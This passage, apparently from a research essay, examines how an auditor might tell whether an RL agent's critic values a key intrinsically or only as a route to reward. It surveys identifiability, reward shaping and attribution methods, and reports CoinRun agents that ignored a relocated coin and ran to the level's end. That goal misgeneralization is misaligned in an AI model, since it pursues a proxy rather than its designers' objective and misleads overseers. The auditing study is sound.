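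Marklund and colleagues describe the same problem in people. Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, and an assistant that sees only her choice can't tell whether she enjoys vegetables or eats them for her health.

The definition of intrinsic value used so far counts both cases as intrinsic if the agent can observe that the chest is gone, but the difference still matters for predicting what the agent will do next. An agent that expects a chest might carry its key to the places where chests usually stand and stop once it learns that they are empty, whereas an agent that wants the key itself has no reason to take it anywhere.

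#### What the critic adds to behaviour

An auditor with access to the critic can learn more than one who only watches the agent. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, studied agents that maximise reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random. They proved that for any such agent's policy and any value function, exactly one reward function produces both. Behaviour alone therefore gives no direct information about the value function, but the two together determine the reward.

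Counting unknowns makes this plausible. A maze with 1,000 states and four possible moves in each has 4,000 rewards to find. The policy supplies 3,000 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state must sum to 1. A correct critic supplies the other 1,000, one for each state.

But the theorem assumes the transitions are known. If an auditor must also work out what the agent expects each move to lead to, the same maze has 1,000 × 4 × 1,000 = 4 million more probabilities to estimate, and the critic's 1,000 numbers are too few to determine them.

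Economists deal with this by assuming either the reward or the beliefs and inferring the other. The survey *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work on professional tennis players that takes the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and infers what servers believe about each direction of serve. An auditor could likewise make either assumption, since the critic's output is compatible with both. Every residual is a false expectation if the auditor assumes that the agent's reward is the one the designer wrote, but a want if the auditor assumes that the agent knows there is no chest.

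#### A residual with no effect on choices

Research on reward shaping shows that a residual may not even correspond to a tendency to collect keys. Shaping, which adds rewards to speed up learning, can go badly wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recalls an agent that learned to ride a simulated bicycle. Its designers rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles.

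Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the following reward to each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Whatever the agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential, it loses when it leaves. The best policies stay the same, but the value of every state changes from V(s) to V(s) − Φ(s). Subtracting Φ(s) from both sides of the Bellman equation proves this, because the result is the Bellman equation for the shaped reward. Ng and colleagues also showed that, apart from rescaling the reward, no other change preserves the best policies in every environment.

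Now let Φ be −5 when the agent holds a key in a maze without a chest, and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key gives a reward of 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5, and each further step with the key gives 0.9 × (−5) + 5 = 0.5. The critic for this reward has a residual of exactly 5. But an agent gains nothing by fetching the key, because the later rewards are worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 at pickup, which only offsets the initial −4.5. Its best choices are the same as those of an agent rewarded only for chests.

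*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains the cancellation in terms of the *advantage*, which is how much better an action is than the policy's average in that state. The potential lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so it does not change the advantage. A high value for having a key is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that an agent would go and get one.

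#### What cutting the route can settle

Changing the environment is still a sensible response to these ambiguities, because accounts of an agent that predict the same behaviour in one environment can predict different behaviour in another. The *Dynamic Discrete Choice* survey gives an extreme example, in which the reward for each move is the logarithm of the probability that the agent makes it. This reward fits the agent's behaviour perfectly, but it implies that the agent wants every habitual step towards the key for its own sake. Watching the agent in the same maze can't refute this. If the auditor changes what the moves lead to, however, an agent with this reward should carry on as before, while an agent that wants chests should change course.

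Cao and colleagues proved that observing one agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its reward up to a constant. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) considers an experimenter who can rearrange a maze at will, and shows that observing the agent in a few well-chosen environments can remove the ambiguity that comes from having seen it in too few. Some ambiguity remains whatever the experimenter does. For example, an agent that gets the same reward for everything may behave in any way, so no experiment can rule out that reward.

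These results require an agent that understands each environment and acts well in it. A frozen critic trained only on mazes with chests doesn't meet this condition, yet it is the critic an auditor would want to test. It may predict the same outcome even after the auditor cuts the route.

The training record can't distinguish the two kinds of value either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) defines *goal-environment ambiguity* as the case where two objectives have the same best policies in every training environment. "Open chests" and "collect keys" would be such a pair if every key opened a chest and collecting keys never required a different move from opening chests. The paper proves that if two such objectives diverge badly outside those environments, a training method that could return any agent fully capable in training could return one that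 pursues the wrong objective in new environments.

Like the theorem of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, this shows that a bad outcome is possible, not how likely it is. It also doesn't settle whether a critic's output reflects what the agent wants or what it expects, because Friedl and colleagues define misgeneralization for agents that remain fully capable in the new environment. A critic's prediction of a chest where there is none may reflect a mistaken model of the maze even if the goal is right.

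### When a residual is correct

A purely instrumental critic can have a residual above 0. Suppose one in ten of the mazes that appear to have no chest actually has one just out of sight, and an agent with a key opens it on the next move. The key is then worth 0.1 × 10 = 1. This is *option value*, the value of being able to use something if the occasion arises. A correct critic would therefore have a residual of 1 in these mazes, not 0.

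The same arithmetic shows how much of a residual an auditor can explain this way. A residual of 5 would require a hidden chest in half of the mazes, or in more than half if reaching the chest took time.

A key can also be useful in a later maze. If the agent takes its key into the next maze and opens a chest there on the eleventh move from now, the key is worth 10 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5, even though the present maze has no chest. In Crafter, players gather wood to make several tools, so removing one use of wood leaves the others. The auditor has to remove every use that leads to reward, or work out what the remaining uses are worth.

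*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) gives a more general reason to expect positive residuals. It builds on Good's theorem, which states that free information never has negative value to an agent that maximises expected utility, because the agent can always ignore it. Similarly, an agent loses nothing by having a free key if it can leave the key unused. The paper finds some support for the claim that agents with many different goals would acquire resources, but notes that real choices rarely satisfy the strict conditions of its proofs. An auditor's benchmark for a residual is therefore the key's correct option value, which may be above 0.

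Varying the chance of reward, instead of cutting it to 0, can test for sensible option value. *Utility Engineering* (2025) did something similar with language models, using 20 small scenarios, each with two starting states, two final outcomes, and probabilities linking them. One starting state might lead to the good outcome 70% of the time and the other 20%. If the good outcome is worth 10 and the bad one 0, a model that values the starting states only as means should rate them at 7 and 2. The study measured how far the models' ratings departed from the best-fitting pattern of this kind, and reported that the fit became increasingly close.

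An auditor could show the critic a sign in the maze giving the chance p that a chest will appear, if the critic had learned to read such signs. The correct rating is 10p. A critic that outputs 5 + 5p responds to the chance of reward but has a residual of 5 when that chance is 0. Outputs that fall on a line at several values of p are also harder to dismiss as a fluke than a single odd output.

### States the critic never saw

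If keys and chests always appeared together in training, the critic's output for a key without a chest depends on how the network extrapolates. An output of 5 might reflect the key, or what the network produces for any picture slightly different from those in training. Subtracting V(0, 0) removes the separate effect of the missing chest, but not the effect of the unfamiliar combination.

This makes the auditor's job difficult, because further updates will usually have removed any residual in states that were common in training, and the states where a residual can survive are mostly those where the critic's output is least reliable.

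The auditor can roughly estimate the noise with a placebo, by removing an object that never affected reward, such as a torch on the wall, and measuring how far the critic's output moves. If removing torches often shifts the estimate by 4 or 5, a residual of 5 for the key means little. The auditor can also block the key's route to reward in several ways, such as removing the chest, walling it off, leaving it open and empty, or giving the agent a key of the wrong colour. A residual that stays near 5 in all of these cases is more likely to come from the key than one that appears only when the chest is removed.

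Some games produce useless keys without any editing. For example, an agent may open the last chest and still hold a spare key. This state occurs in ordinary play, so the critic's input looks normal and the test is cleaner. The test is also easier, because the critic may already have learned from such states. A low residual there doesn't guarantee a low residual in a maze that never had a chest.

### Three ways to check a residual

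An auditor can deal with option value by training a reference critic, a new network that learns to estimate returns for the same frozen policy in mazes with and without chests. If the audited critic has a residual of 5 and the reference critic has a residual of 1, the excess is 4. Training the reference critic directly on observed returns would be safer than TD learning, which let errors spread from state to state in the two-room experiment of Penedones and colleagues.

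In a small game, the auditor can average the returns from many runs instead of using the second network. If one maze in ten has a hidden chest, returns have a standard deviation of 3, so about 900 runs would measure the key's value to within roughly 0.1. Either method needs a realistic mix of mazes, because the proportion with hidden chests determines the key's true value. Both methods can show that the audited critic is wrong but not why, because an excess of 4 could come from value assigned to the key itself or from a mistaken prediction of a chest.

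To separate those, one might train another output to predict how likely the agent is to open a chest, discounted for delay. If it gives 0.5 for a maze with no chest, a false expectation explains the residual of 5. If it gives 0, the residual has some other cause. This output would serve the same purpose as the pleasantness ratings in the experiment by Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, which gave them evidence about the outcome separate from the key presses.

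But this separation is easy to lose. When only chests give reward, and each gives 10, the discounted chance of opening one is the value divided by 10. An output trained on the same mazes as the critic is therefore learning the same function at a tenth of the scale, and may well learn 0.5k + 0.5c where the critic learned 5k + 5c. Its agreement with the critic would then prove nothing. The output needs to be trained in mazes where the numbers of keys and chests vary independently.

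A more modest test is to check whether the critic's internal features record that the chest is missing. If they don't, the residual seems to result from a failure to detect the chest's absence. If they do and the estimate is still 5, the later layers are giving the key value regardless of the chest. This is about as close as a critic's estimate can come to valuing the key intrinsically, although one could still describe it as a prediction that ignores relevant information.

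The remaining check is to resume training in mazes without chests and watch whether the value falls. A fall wouldn't show what produced the estimate, because TD learning normally pulls any estimate towards 0 when the game gives no reward. If the value instead settles at 5, some part of the training may be giving the agent a reward of 0.5 a step for holding keys, and the auditor should look for it in the reward function. Another possible explanation is that the network can't represent mazes with and without chests separately.

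*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) proved that even a detailed record of the updates can be ambiguous. For example, two learners could be in a maze without a chest. One starts with a value of 5 for holding the key and receives only the game's reward of 0. The other starts at 0 and receives a shaping reward of −0.5 a step, based on a potential of 5 for holding the key. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first update lowers both values by 0.05. If the learners have the same experiences, all their later updates match too. Their choices also match if they depend only on differences between the values of actions, as in most common methods.

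The proof is for learners that store values in a table, so it may hold only roughly for neural networks. The two learners' estimates stay 5 apart throughout, but an auditor who records only changes and behaviour will miss this difference. Since further training overwrites the original estimates, the auditor should save a frozen copy of the critic and take the cut-route readings from it before training resumes.

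## Which attribution methods can show the difference?

Attribution methods can divide a critic's output among regions of the input, features inside the network, types of reward, training episodes, or the events behind the estimate. An auditor needs a method that assigns different contributions for critics with different residual values. The three toy critics, 10kc, 5k + 5c and 10k, are convenient test cases because they agree on every training maze but have residuals of 0, 5 and 10 for the key.

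### Gradients and deletions

The simplest method takes the gradient of the output with respect to each input, which is how fast the output changes when that input changes slightly. A *gradient map* colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. In a maze with both objects, the gradients for key and chest are 10 and 10 if the critic computes 10kc, 5 and 5 if it computes 5k + 5c, and 10 and 0 if it computes 10k.

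That separates all three, but only because the toy critics have simple formulas. A gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, and removing a chest is a large one. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At an input of 2 its gradient is 0, although setting the input to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0. A critic's output can flatten in the same way. Once the critic has detected a chest, making the chest pixels slightly brighter may not change its estimate, so the map would show the chest as irrelevant even though the estimate depends on it entirely.

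Deleting one object at a time avoids this. Deleting the key lowers the three outputs by 10, 5 and 10, and deleting the chest lowers them by 10, 5 and 0. For 10kc, the two falls add up to 20, twice the output, because all of the output depends on each object. The cut-route comparison also begins by deleting the chest. Each critic's remaining output is its residual, because all three critics output 0 for an empty maze.

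### Integrated gradients

Sums like 20 out of 10 are awkward if one wants to say how much each feature contributed. *Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced, produces contributions that add up. It needs a *baseline*, a reference input that represents the absence of whatever the user wants to explain. For pictures this is often an all-black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and accumulates the gradients on the way. Feature i contributes

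IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

The contributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called *completeness*. As α increases along the line, feature i changes at the rate xᵢ − xᵢ′, and the output changes at the sum of these rates, each multiplied by the gradient for that feature. Integrating this sum gives the total change in output, and integrating each term gives that feature's contribution. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient calculations are enough to approximate the integral.

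Now take a maze with both objects and an empty maze as the baseline. Along the line, k and c both equal α. The gradient of 10kc for the key is 10c, or 10α, which averages 5, and the chest gets 5 by the same calculation. For 5k + 5c, both gradients are 5 all the way. Integrated gradients therefore gives the same answer for a critic with no residual and a critic with a residual of 5. Other baselines give other answers:

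| Critic | Residual value | Empty baseline | Baseline with chest only | Baseline with key only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10kc | 0 | key 5, chest 5 | key 10, chest 0 | key 0, chest 10 |
| 5k + 5c | 5 | key 5, chest 5 | key 5, chest 0 | key 0, chest 5 |
| 10k | 10 | key 10, chest 0 | key 10, chest 0 | key 0, chest 0 |

If the baseline contains the chest, the key gets all 10 under the correct critic, just as it does under 10k. Only the baseline with a key and no chest separates all three critics, because using it means evaluating V(1, 0). When the input and baseline differ in a single object, by completeness that object's contribution equals the difference between the critic's two outputs, which an auditor could have read off without any gradients.

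Mazes with several keys and chests can be even more misleading. An agent can open only as many chests as the smaller of the number of keys and the number of chests, so a correct critic, ignoring delay, would output 10 × min(keys, chests). Sundararajan and colleagues work through this function, without the 10, for inputs of 1 and 3. With one key, three chests and an empty baseline, integrated gradients gives the key all 10 and the chests nothing, because keys are scarcer at every point on the line from the baseline to the input. A purely instrumental critic would therefore get the same attributions as one that outputs 10 × keys. Shapley values, described below, would give the key and the chests 5 each, and Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

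Attribution is more useful when the input is a picture with thousands of pixels. It makes sense to first cut the key's route to reward by removing the chest, and then run the attribution. If the critic outputs 5 for a maze without a chest, integrated gradients can divide that 5 among the key, the walls and the agent's position. The result also depends on the baseline. The factor xᵢ − xᵢ′ is 0 wherever a pixel matches its baseline, so a black key gets no credit when the baseline is a black image, whatever the critic computes. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) also warns against all-zero baselines, since what zero means can be arbitrary. An empty maze seems a better baseline here than a black image.

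Mathematical proofs don't settle the choice of baseline. Several theorems single out integrated gradients as the only method that meets some list of reasonable conditions, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each theorem fixes the class of methods and the path in advance. One of the usual conditions, *implementation invariance*, requires identical attributions for any two networks that give the same output on every input. Attributions that meet this condition depend only on the critic's outputs, so an auditor who could query the critic on enough inputs would learn nothing more from them.

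### Shapley values

The *Shapley value* comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. In a network, a feature's Shapley value is the average change in output when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time. With an empty baseline, the key adds 0 to the output of the critic 10kc if it is added first and 10 if it is added second, for an average of 5. The key also gets 5 from the critic 5k + 5c, so Shapley values, like integrated gradients, don't distinguish the two critics.

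Computing Shapley values requires the critic's output when some features are unknown, but a network can't take an input with gaps. One solution is to fill the gaps from a baseline. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) mainly uses a *conditional* version, which averages the critic's outputs over the states the agent visits that match the known features. In its example, a car passes a road sign that points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, then one that points left and gives 2 miles. The predicted returns are 8 and 9, so the prediction with neither feature known is 8.5. At the second sign, distance and direction each get +0.25. Direction gets as much credit as distance because the car sees a left arrow only when it is close to its destination.

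The same thing happens with keys. Suppose half of all training mazes have both objects and half have neither. The average output is 5 when nothing is known about the maze. Learning that there is a key raises it to 10, because every maze with a key also has a chest. Learning about the chest then adds nothing. The key therefore adds 5 if it is learned first and 0 if it is learned second, so its attribution is the average, 2.5. The chest gets 2.5 in the same way. The chest gets 2.5 even for the critic 10k, which ignores chests, because the calculation uses only mazes on which all three critics agree and so gives them all the same attributions.

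A *marginal* version fills in the unknown features from randomly chosen training states, regardless of the known features. This creates mazes with a key and no chest. Beechey and colleagues avoid this version because they argue that outputs for impossible states are hard to interpret. Their objection has force, since critics can be unreliable off-distribution, but this audit needs those mazes. In a maze with a key and no chest, the marginal Shapley values for the key are 0, 2.5 and 5 for the three critics. Each is half the critic's residual, because half of the mazes used for comparison already have a key. In a maze with both objects, the values are 2.5, 2.5 and 5, so the correct critic again gets the same value as 5k + 5c.

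An auditor also has to choose the right quantity to explain. Beechey and colleagues distinguish the *prediction* of return from the *outcome*, the return that the policy would get if it couldn't see some of the features. In tic-tac-toe between perfect players, every game is a draw, so no square affects the prediction, but some squares affect the outcome because the agent would lose if it couldn't see them. When a critic outputs 10 in a maze without a chest, only attributions of the prediction can expose the error. The outcome is 0 whatever the agent sees, so attributions of the outcome are all 0.

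Exact Shapley values are also hard to compute because they require an output for every subset of the features, which means 65,536 subsets for the 16 squares of a small Minesweeper board. Beechey and colleagues treat that game as close to the limit of exact calculation. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, instead train networks to estimate the values for all states at once. They prove that a sufficiently flexible network, trained to the optimum, recovers the exact values, but only for states the policy visits. To use their method on useless keys, an auditor would have to run the policy in mazes without chests and add those states to the data.

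### Why completeness gets in the way

The correct critic and 5k + 5c get identical attributions of 5, which illustrates a more general problem. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) studies how well a user can infer, from attributions alone, what a model would do if one feature changed. Its theorem covers methods that are complete and *linear*. Here, linear means that when a model only adds up separate functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution that its own function would get. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, are complete and linear.

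Suppose a user has a rule for deciding between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near some input, such as whether raising a feature raises or lowers the output. The rule has some chance of accepting each description when that description is true. These two chances are guaranteed by the theorem to sum to no more than 1 in the worst case over possible models, so the rule does no better there than a coin toss.

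The theorem has two conditions:

- The feature must be able to vary continuously around the input, or at least take more than a few values, and the baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
- The possible models must include ones that show the behaviour in question near the input and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

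The proof relies on the region between the input's neighbourhood and the baseline. Changing the model in that region can make the attribution equal any chosen number without affecting the model's behaviour near the input.

The toy critics only illustrate the theorem, because k and c take just two values and so don't meet its first condition. The theorem is also a worst-case result, and training might rarely produce worst-case models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested real networks on five tabular and three image datasets. They checked whether attributions could be used to infer which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and other local methods did much better on some tabular tasks, but every method was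 close to chance on images.

Attribution can still be useful for the key. The theorem applies when the user asks about one change and the method measures another. If the user asks what the key adds to a maze without a chest, and the baseline is the same maze without the key, completeness guarantees the correct answer. Bilodeau and colleagues similarly recommend defining the task precisely and then querying the model directly. In their example, checking whether a model responds to small changes in ten watermark pixels takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, for a model whose output never changes faster than its input. The cut-route comparison takes four evaluations per maze because the auditor specifies the states in advance.

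Another impossibility result applies to features that rise and fall together, as keys and chests do in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of such features can be faithful, stable and complete at once, because equally accurate models can use the features differently. Retraining might produce 10k one time and 10c the next, and a faithful ranking would have to put the key first for one and the chest first for the other. This matters for judging whether keys are important in general. An auditor examining one particular critic doesn't need stability across retrained copies, but can't assume that a finding applies to them.

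### Features inside the network

The same formulas work on internal features if the auditor treats a hidden layer's activations as the input and the layers after it as the network. Researchers have used this kind of attribution on agents that play the platform game CoinRun.

Attribution to hidden features can sometimes separate critics that input attribution can't. Suppose a hidden layer has one feature for a key (k), one for a chest (c) and one for the pair. If the critic computes 10 times the pair feature, that feature gets all 10 points of attribution, whereas if it computes 5k + 5c, the key and chest features get 5 each. The auditor can see this difference without removing the chest, but has to know which feature is which. All three switch on and off together in the training mazes, so identifying the pair feature requires showing the network a key on its own.

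A critic may also reach a correct estimate in an unexpected way. The formula 10k − 10k(1 − c) equals 10kc, but a network could compute it in two steps, adding 10 for a key and subtracting 10 if it detects a key without a chest. In a maze with both objects, attribution gives the key feature all 10, so the critic looks like one that computes 10k, although its residual is 0. In a maze with a key but no chest, attribution would show +10 and −10 cancelling.

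The output of 0 alone could not show that, so internal attribution provides information here that direct queries do not. It could help show whether retraining had removed a residual or only taught the critic an exception. Research on extinction in animals left that question open.

### Reward components

Another group of methods splits the value by the type of reward it predicts. Suppose the maze also has coins that give a reward of 1 each. The designer can give the critic two outputs, train one on rewards from coins and the other on rewards from chests, and add them to get the total value. This works because the total reward is the sum of the coin and chest rewards, so their expected returns also add up to the total. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) credits Juozapaitis and colleagues (2019) with proposing this *reward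 decomposition* as a way to explain agents. Earlier work had used it to speed up learning.

In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022), MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues extended value decomposition to a broad class of actor-critic methods. A direct implementation performed worse than an ordinary agent, but it did about as well after two changes to the training procedure, so the extra outputs need not reduce performance. They also measured each component's *influence*, which is how far the policy's preferred action would shift if that component disappeared. For a walking robot on an obstacle course, the reward for moving forward had the most influence except when the robot was about to fall into a pit and when it was stuck. At those two moments, the penalty for falling had the most influence.

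Splitting the critic's value into a separate output for each reward doesn't show whether a key is valued as a means to chests or for itself. In both cases the key's value appears in the "chest" output, because the critic learned it from rewards for opening chests. If that output follows the rule 5k + 5c, a useless key still gets 5 under the label "chest". An auditor needs to know whether the key's value still depends on a chest being there, and the label shows only where that value came from.

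Worse, the label might reassure an auditor, since "5 from chests" sounds instrumental. The designer trained this output to predict chest rewards, so a residual in it will always look like a prediction of a chest.

Components still help once the auditor has cut the route. If a key also opens doors that lead to coins, its correct value in a maze without chests is above 0, and a single total mixes that value with any residual. The chest output should still be 0, so a reading of 5 is an error. Components can also expose a reward function that rewards keys directly, because that reward would show up under its own label. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that a component can contribute a large value yet have little influence on the agent's choice if its value is nearly the same for every action. This could be true of the 5 for a useless key that the agent can't drop.

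Attribution to training data has the same limitation. These methods estimate how an output would change if certain training episodes had been missing. For both 10kc and 10k, they would trace the key's value to episodes in which the agent used a key to open a chest. Without those episodes, neither critic would have learned to value keys, but that doesn't show whether the value still depends on a chest. The methods could still show whether any episode with a useless key had lowered the estimate.

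### Expected outcomes

A more promising approach is to identify the future events that would add up to the critic's value estimate. A high estimate that no rewarded event accounts for would suggest that the critic values the key regardless of whether it leads to reward.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) shows that a trained value function generally isn't enough to recover which events the agent expects. In the proof, an agent can take either of two routes, each with a total reward of 2. The value at the start is 2 whichever route the agent expects to take, so one can't infer the route from the value.

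They therefore train a second estimate, a *belief map*, alongside the first. For each state it stores how often the agent expects to visit every other state, with later visits discounted. Adapted to a critic that values states, their update rule is

H(s) ← H(s) + α[1ₛ + γH(s′) − H(s)]

where H(s) is a list with one entry per state, and 1ₛ is a list with a 1 for the present state and 0 everywhere else. This is the TD update with a visit in place of a reward. In the earlier walk from A through B to C, where the agent opens the chest, the map for A settles at 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0.81 for C. Multiplying each entry by the reward for leaving that state gives 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, the correct value of A.

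Yau and colleagues prove that this match holds throughout training if the values and the map are stored in tables and both start at 0. The two match at the start, and every update moves both by the same fraction towards targets that also match.

The guarantee means that the map always accounts for the value, so an auditor can never find the mismatch they are looking for. If the table assigns a value of 5 to a useless key, the map will list half a chest opening. This correctly describes what the agent has learned, but it represents every residual as a false expectation.

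A mismatch can appear in a table if the rewards change after training. If chests now give 0, multiplying A's map by the new rewards gives 0, while the stored value is still 8.1. This shows, without any retraining, that the stored value still reflects a reward that no longer exists. If the chest instead disappears and the table has no separate entry for the new situation, the map is as outdated as the value, and both are still based on reaching a chest.

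With neural networks the guarantee lapses, because they start from random weights. The critic and the map may then generalize differently to a maze without a chest, and the critic might output 5 while the map predicts no chest opening. But the same disagreement could result from chance differences between two networks. To make it trustworthy, the auditor would need at least the following:

- a map trained from the start on the same experience as the critic, with the same policy and discount factor and matching updates
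- a full list of the events that give reward, so that the map can be converted into a value
- evidence that the converted map agrees with the critic in ordinary mazes, and that the disagreement over useless keys recurs with other random starting weights
- a second map trained in mazes where keys and chests vary independently, to show what would really happen.

If neither map predicts a chest and the critic still outputs 5, that value no longer depends on any expected reward. This is the strongest evidence of intrinsic value that this method could give.

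Experiments on blackjack show that such maps can reveal false expectations. Yau and colleagues compared a well-trained agent with one that had learned from a small, fixed set of recorded games. The second agent's map gave a higher chance of going bust after taking another card, which explained why it stopped drawing too early. Simulating future games would have shown only the real chances. A maze with 1,000 states needs a million entries, and Yau and colleagues say the method best suits problems small enough for a table, though it also gave readable maps for deep networks on a pole-balancing task and a simulated taxi.

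*Successor features* reduce this burden by predicting discounted totals of a few chosen features instead of visits to every state. The value is a weighted sum of these totals. This could separate the two earlier explanations for a residual of 5. Wanting the key would appear as a weight of 0.5 on "key in hand", while expecting a chest would appear as a prediction of half a chest opening.

In practice, though, the weights normally come from fitting the game's actual rewards. Carrying a key gave a reward of 0 on every step, so the fit will set its weight to 0, and any residual has to appear as a false prediction of a chest. A weight above 0 would point to a fault in the reward function.

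*Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024) notes that nobody had shown that methods for dividing value among future states work in complex environments. It instead splits the value estimate into a predicted reward for each future step. For a useless key, an auditor could watch how these predictions change while the agent waits. If the critic always predicts a reward three steps ahead, however long the agent waits, that would suggest that the key triggers the prediction.

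### Do the explanations match the networks?

Researchers have repeatedly found attribution maps that look convincing but reveal little about the network. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues compared maps for trained image classifiers with maps for the same networks with randomised weights. Some popular methods produced nearly the same picture for both, so those maps mostly traced the image. In 2020, Atrey and colleagues examined maps for agents playing Atari games. They changed the game, for example by moving objects, and found that the agents often did not respond as the maps had led people to expect.

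More recent tests show large differences between methods. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (*Why the Agent Made that Decision*, 2025) kept the parts of a game picture that an attribution map marked as important, replaced the rest with background, and checked whether the agent still chose the same action. On Super Mario Bros, two older methods designed for reinforcement learning, which alter small parts of the picture and measure the effect, passed this test 16.9% of the time. A new method, VisionMask, passed 95.9% of the time. The gap was much smaller on a driving simulator, where the older methods passed 92.7% and 97.6% of the time and VisionMask passed 98.1%.

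VisionMask's score is partly due to its training, which rewards masks that preserve the agent's action. In the opposite test, which removes the marked parts to see whether the agent's choice changes, another method did slightly better on Super Mario Bros. Zuo and colleagues say the older methods failed because they change one region at a time and miss the joint effect of several. They add that an altered picture may not correspond to any possible state of the game.

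These tests concerned agents' actions, and passing one would not show that a method can find a residual value. Suppose an auditor looks for the smallest part of a maze that keeps a critic's output at 10. If the critic computes 10k, that part is the key alone. If it computes either 10kc or 5k + 5c, that part is the key and the chest, so even a perfectly faithful mask would not reveal the residual value of 5 that 5k + 5c gives the key. A better check starts in a maze without a chest. If the map assigns 5 of the critic's output to the key, removing the key should lower the output by about 5, and randomising the critic's weights should make the attribution disappear.

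## What did attribution reveal about the CoinRun agent that ignored the coin?

The best-documented test of attribution on a critic comes from CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level, dodges enemies and buzzsaws, and collects a coin. A program generates each level, but in the standard game the coin is always at the far right end, and collecting it gives the only reward. Reaching the end is therefore a proxy for getting the coin. One team ran attribution on a CoinRun critic in 2020, a year before another team moved the coin, so we can check what an auditor could have learned from the method before knowing that anything was wrong.

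### The coin as good news

Jacob Hilton and colleagues trained a convolutional network with PPO for about 2 billion steps. The network had no memory. It took a single 64×64-pixel image and produced move probabilities and a value estimate. The only reward was a fixed bonus for reaching the coin, so the value estimate amounted to the discounted chance of finishing the level. With a discount factor of 0.999, a coin 100 steps away counted for about 90% of its full value.

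The researchers applied integrated gradients to the third of five convolutional layers, with a baseline of zero activations. This layer has 32 channels at every position in the picture, too many to read one by one, so they reduced the attributions to a few recurring patterns and named each after the pictures that activated it most strongly. One pattern responded to coins, another to buzzsaws, and another to enemies moving left. Coins usually got positive attribution, which the researchers described as "good news", and hazards usually got negative attribution.

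Attribution could explain individual errors in the value estimate. At one point the estimate jumped from 95% to 98% for one step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. At another point it fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the crouching agent for a buzzsaw.

The team also tested two of the hazard features by removing them from the network. Without its buzzsaw feature, the agent lost 12.76% of levels to buzzsaws instead of 0.37%, and it lost about as many levels to other causes as before. When the team left the network intact and made the buzzsaws invisible, the agent lost 32.2% of levels to them, so it must have had other ways of detecting them besides that feature. The team also removed the feature for enemies moving left but, unfortunately, not the one for coins. If the agent had still finished nearly every level without it, that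 would have been a strong hint that the policy didn't need to see the coin.

The usual test of generalization did not reveal the problem either, because the test levels also had the coin at the end. Networks trained on 100,000 levels finished about 99% of levels drawn from the full range the game can generate, while networks trained on only 100 levels finished about 63%.

Hilton and colleagues hypothesized that features become interpretable when training varies enough at the relevant level of description. Two of them rated the features of each network, and on average they found 84% interpretable after training on 100,000 levels and 20% after training on 100. They called the ratings subjective and the hypothesis highly unproven. If the hypothesis is right, it suggests that trouble in CoinRun is likely to involve the coin's position. The layout of platforms and hazards changed from level to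 level, but the coin was always at the end, so training did little to make the network value the coin separately from the end of the level.

### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained their own PPO agents on 100,000 standard levels and then moved the coin to random reachable places. The agents still avoided obstacles and enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, collecting it only when they happened to bump into it. The team also tested Hilton's published network in the altered levels, and it behaved the same way, running past the coin even though the coin had raised its critic's value estimate.

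Rohin Shah and colleagues reproduced the behaviour in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), where agents trained with more varied coin positions did go for the coin. Stuart Armstrong and colleagues also reproduced it in *CoinRun* (2023). Their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of altered levels, compared with 55.50% for their baseline agent. An agent running to the right will hit many coins by accident. The gap of 3.6 points would be unremarkable over 1,000 levels per agent, where its standard error is about 2.2 points, but hard to dismiss as chance over 10,000. The standard agent may therefore have a slight tendency to go for the coin.

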